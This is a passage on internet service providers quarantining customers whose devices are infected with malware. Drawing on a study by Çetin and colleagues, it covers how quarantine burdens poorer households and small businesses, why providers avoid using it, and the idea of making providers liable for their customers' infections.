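Penalties can fall hardest on those least able to comply. The same quarantine deprives one household of an evening of television and another of its income. Eighteen of the 97 customers said they could not work, and the angriest were people who ran small businesses on a household contract. Eleven asked for a technician at their own expense. Over a third of interviewees had little or no confidence that they could solve such a problem, though they were no less likely to succeed than the others. A flat fee has the same weakness, because it takes a larger share of a poor household's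 income. Free technical help can soften this by making protection cheaper without weakening the penalty for those who still don't protect themselves.

The provider never quarantined its business customers, although their infections lasted longest, with a median of 198 hours. It also exempted customers of its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues explain that quarantine costs a provider money and may drive customers away, and that only a fraction of providers use it. Much like the owner of an infected camera, the provider would pay for a clean-up that mostly benefits other networks. The researchers suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for their customers' infections. The provider would then face an infection charge too, and many countries already have a mild version of this, a legal duty of care.
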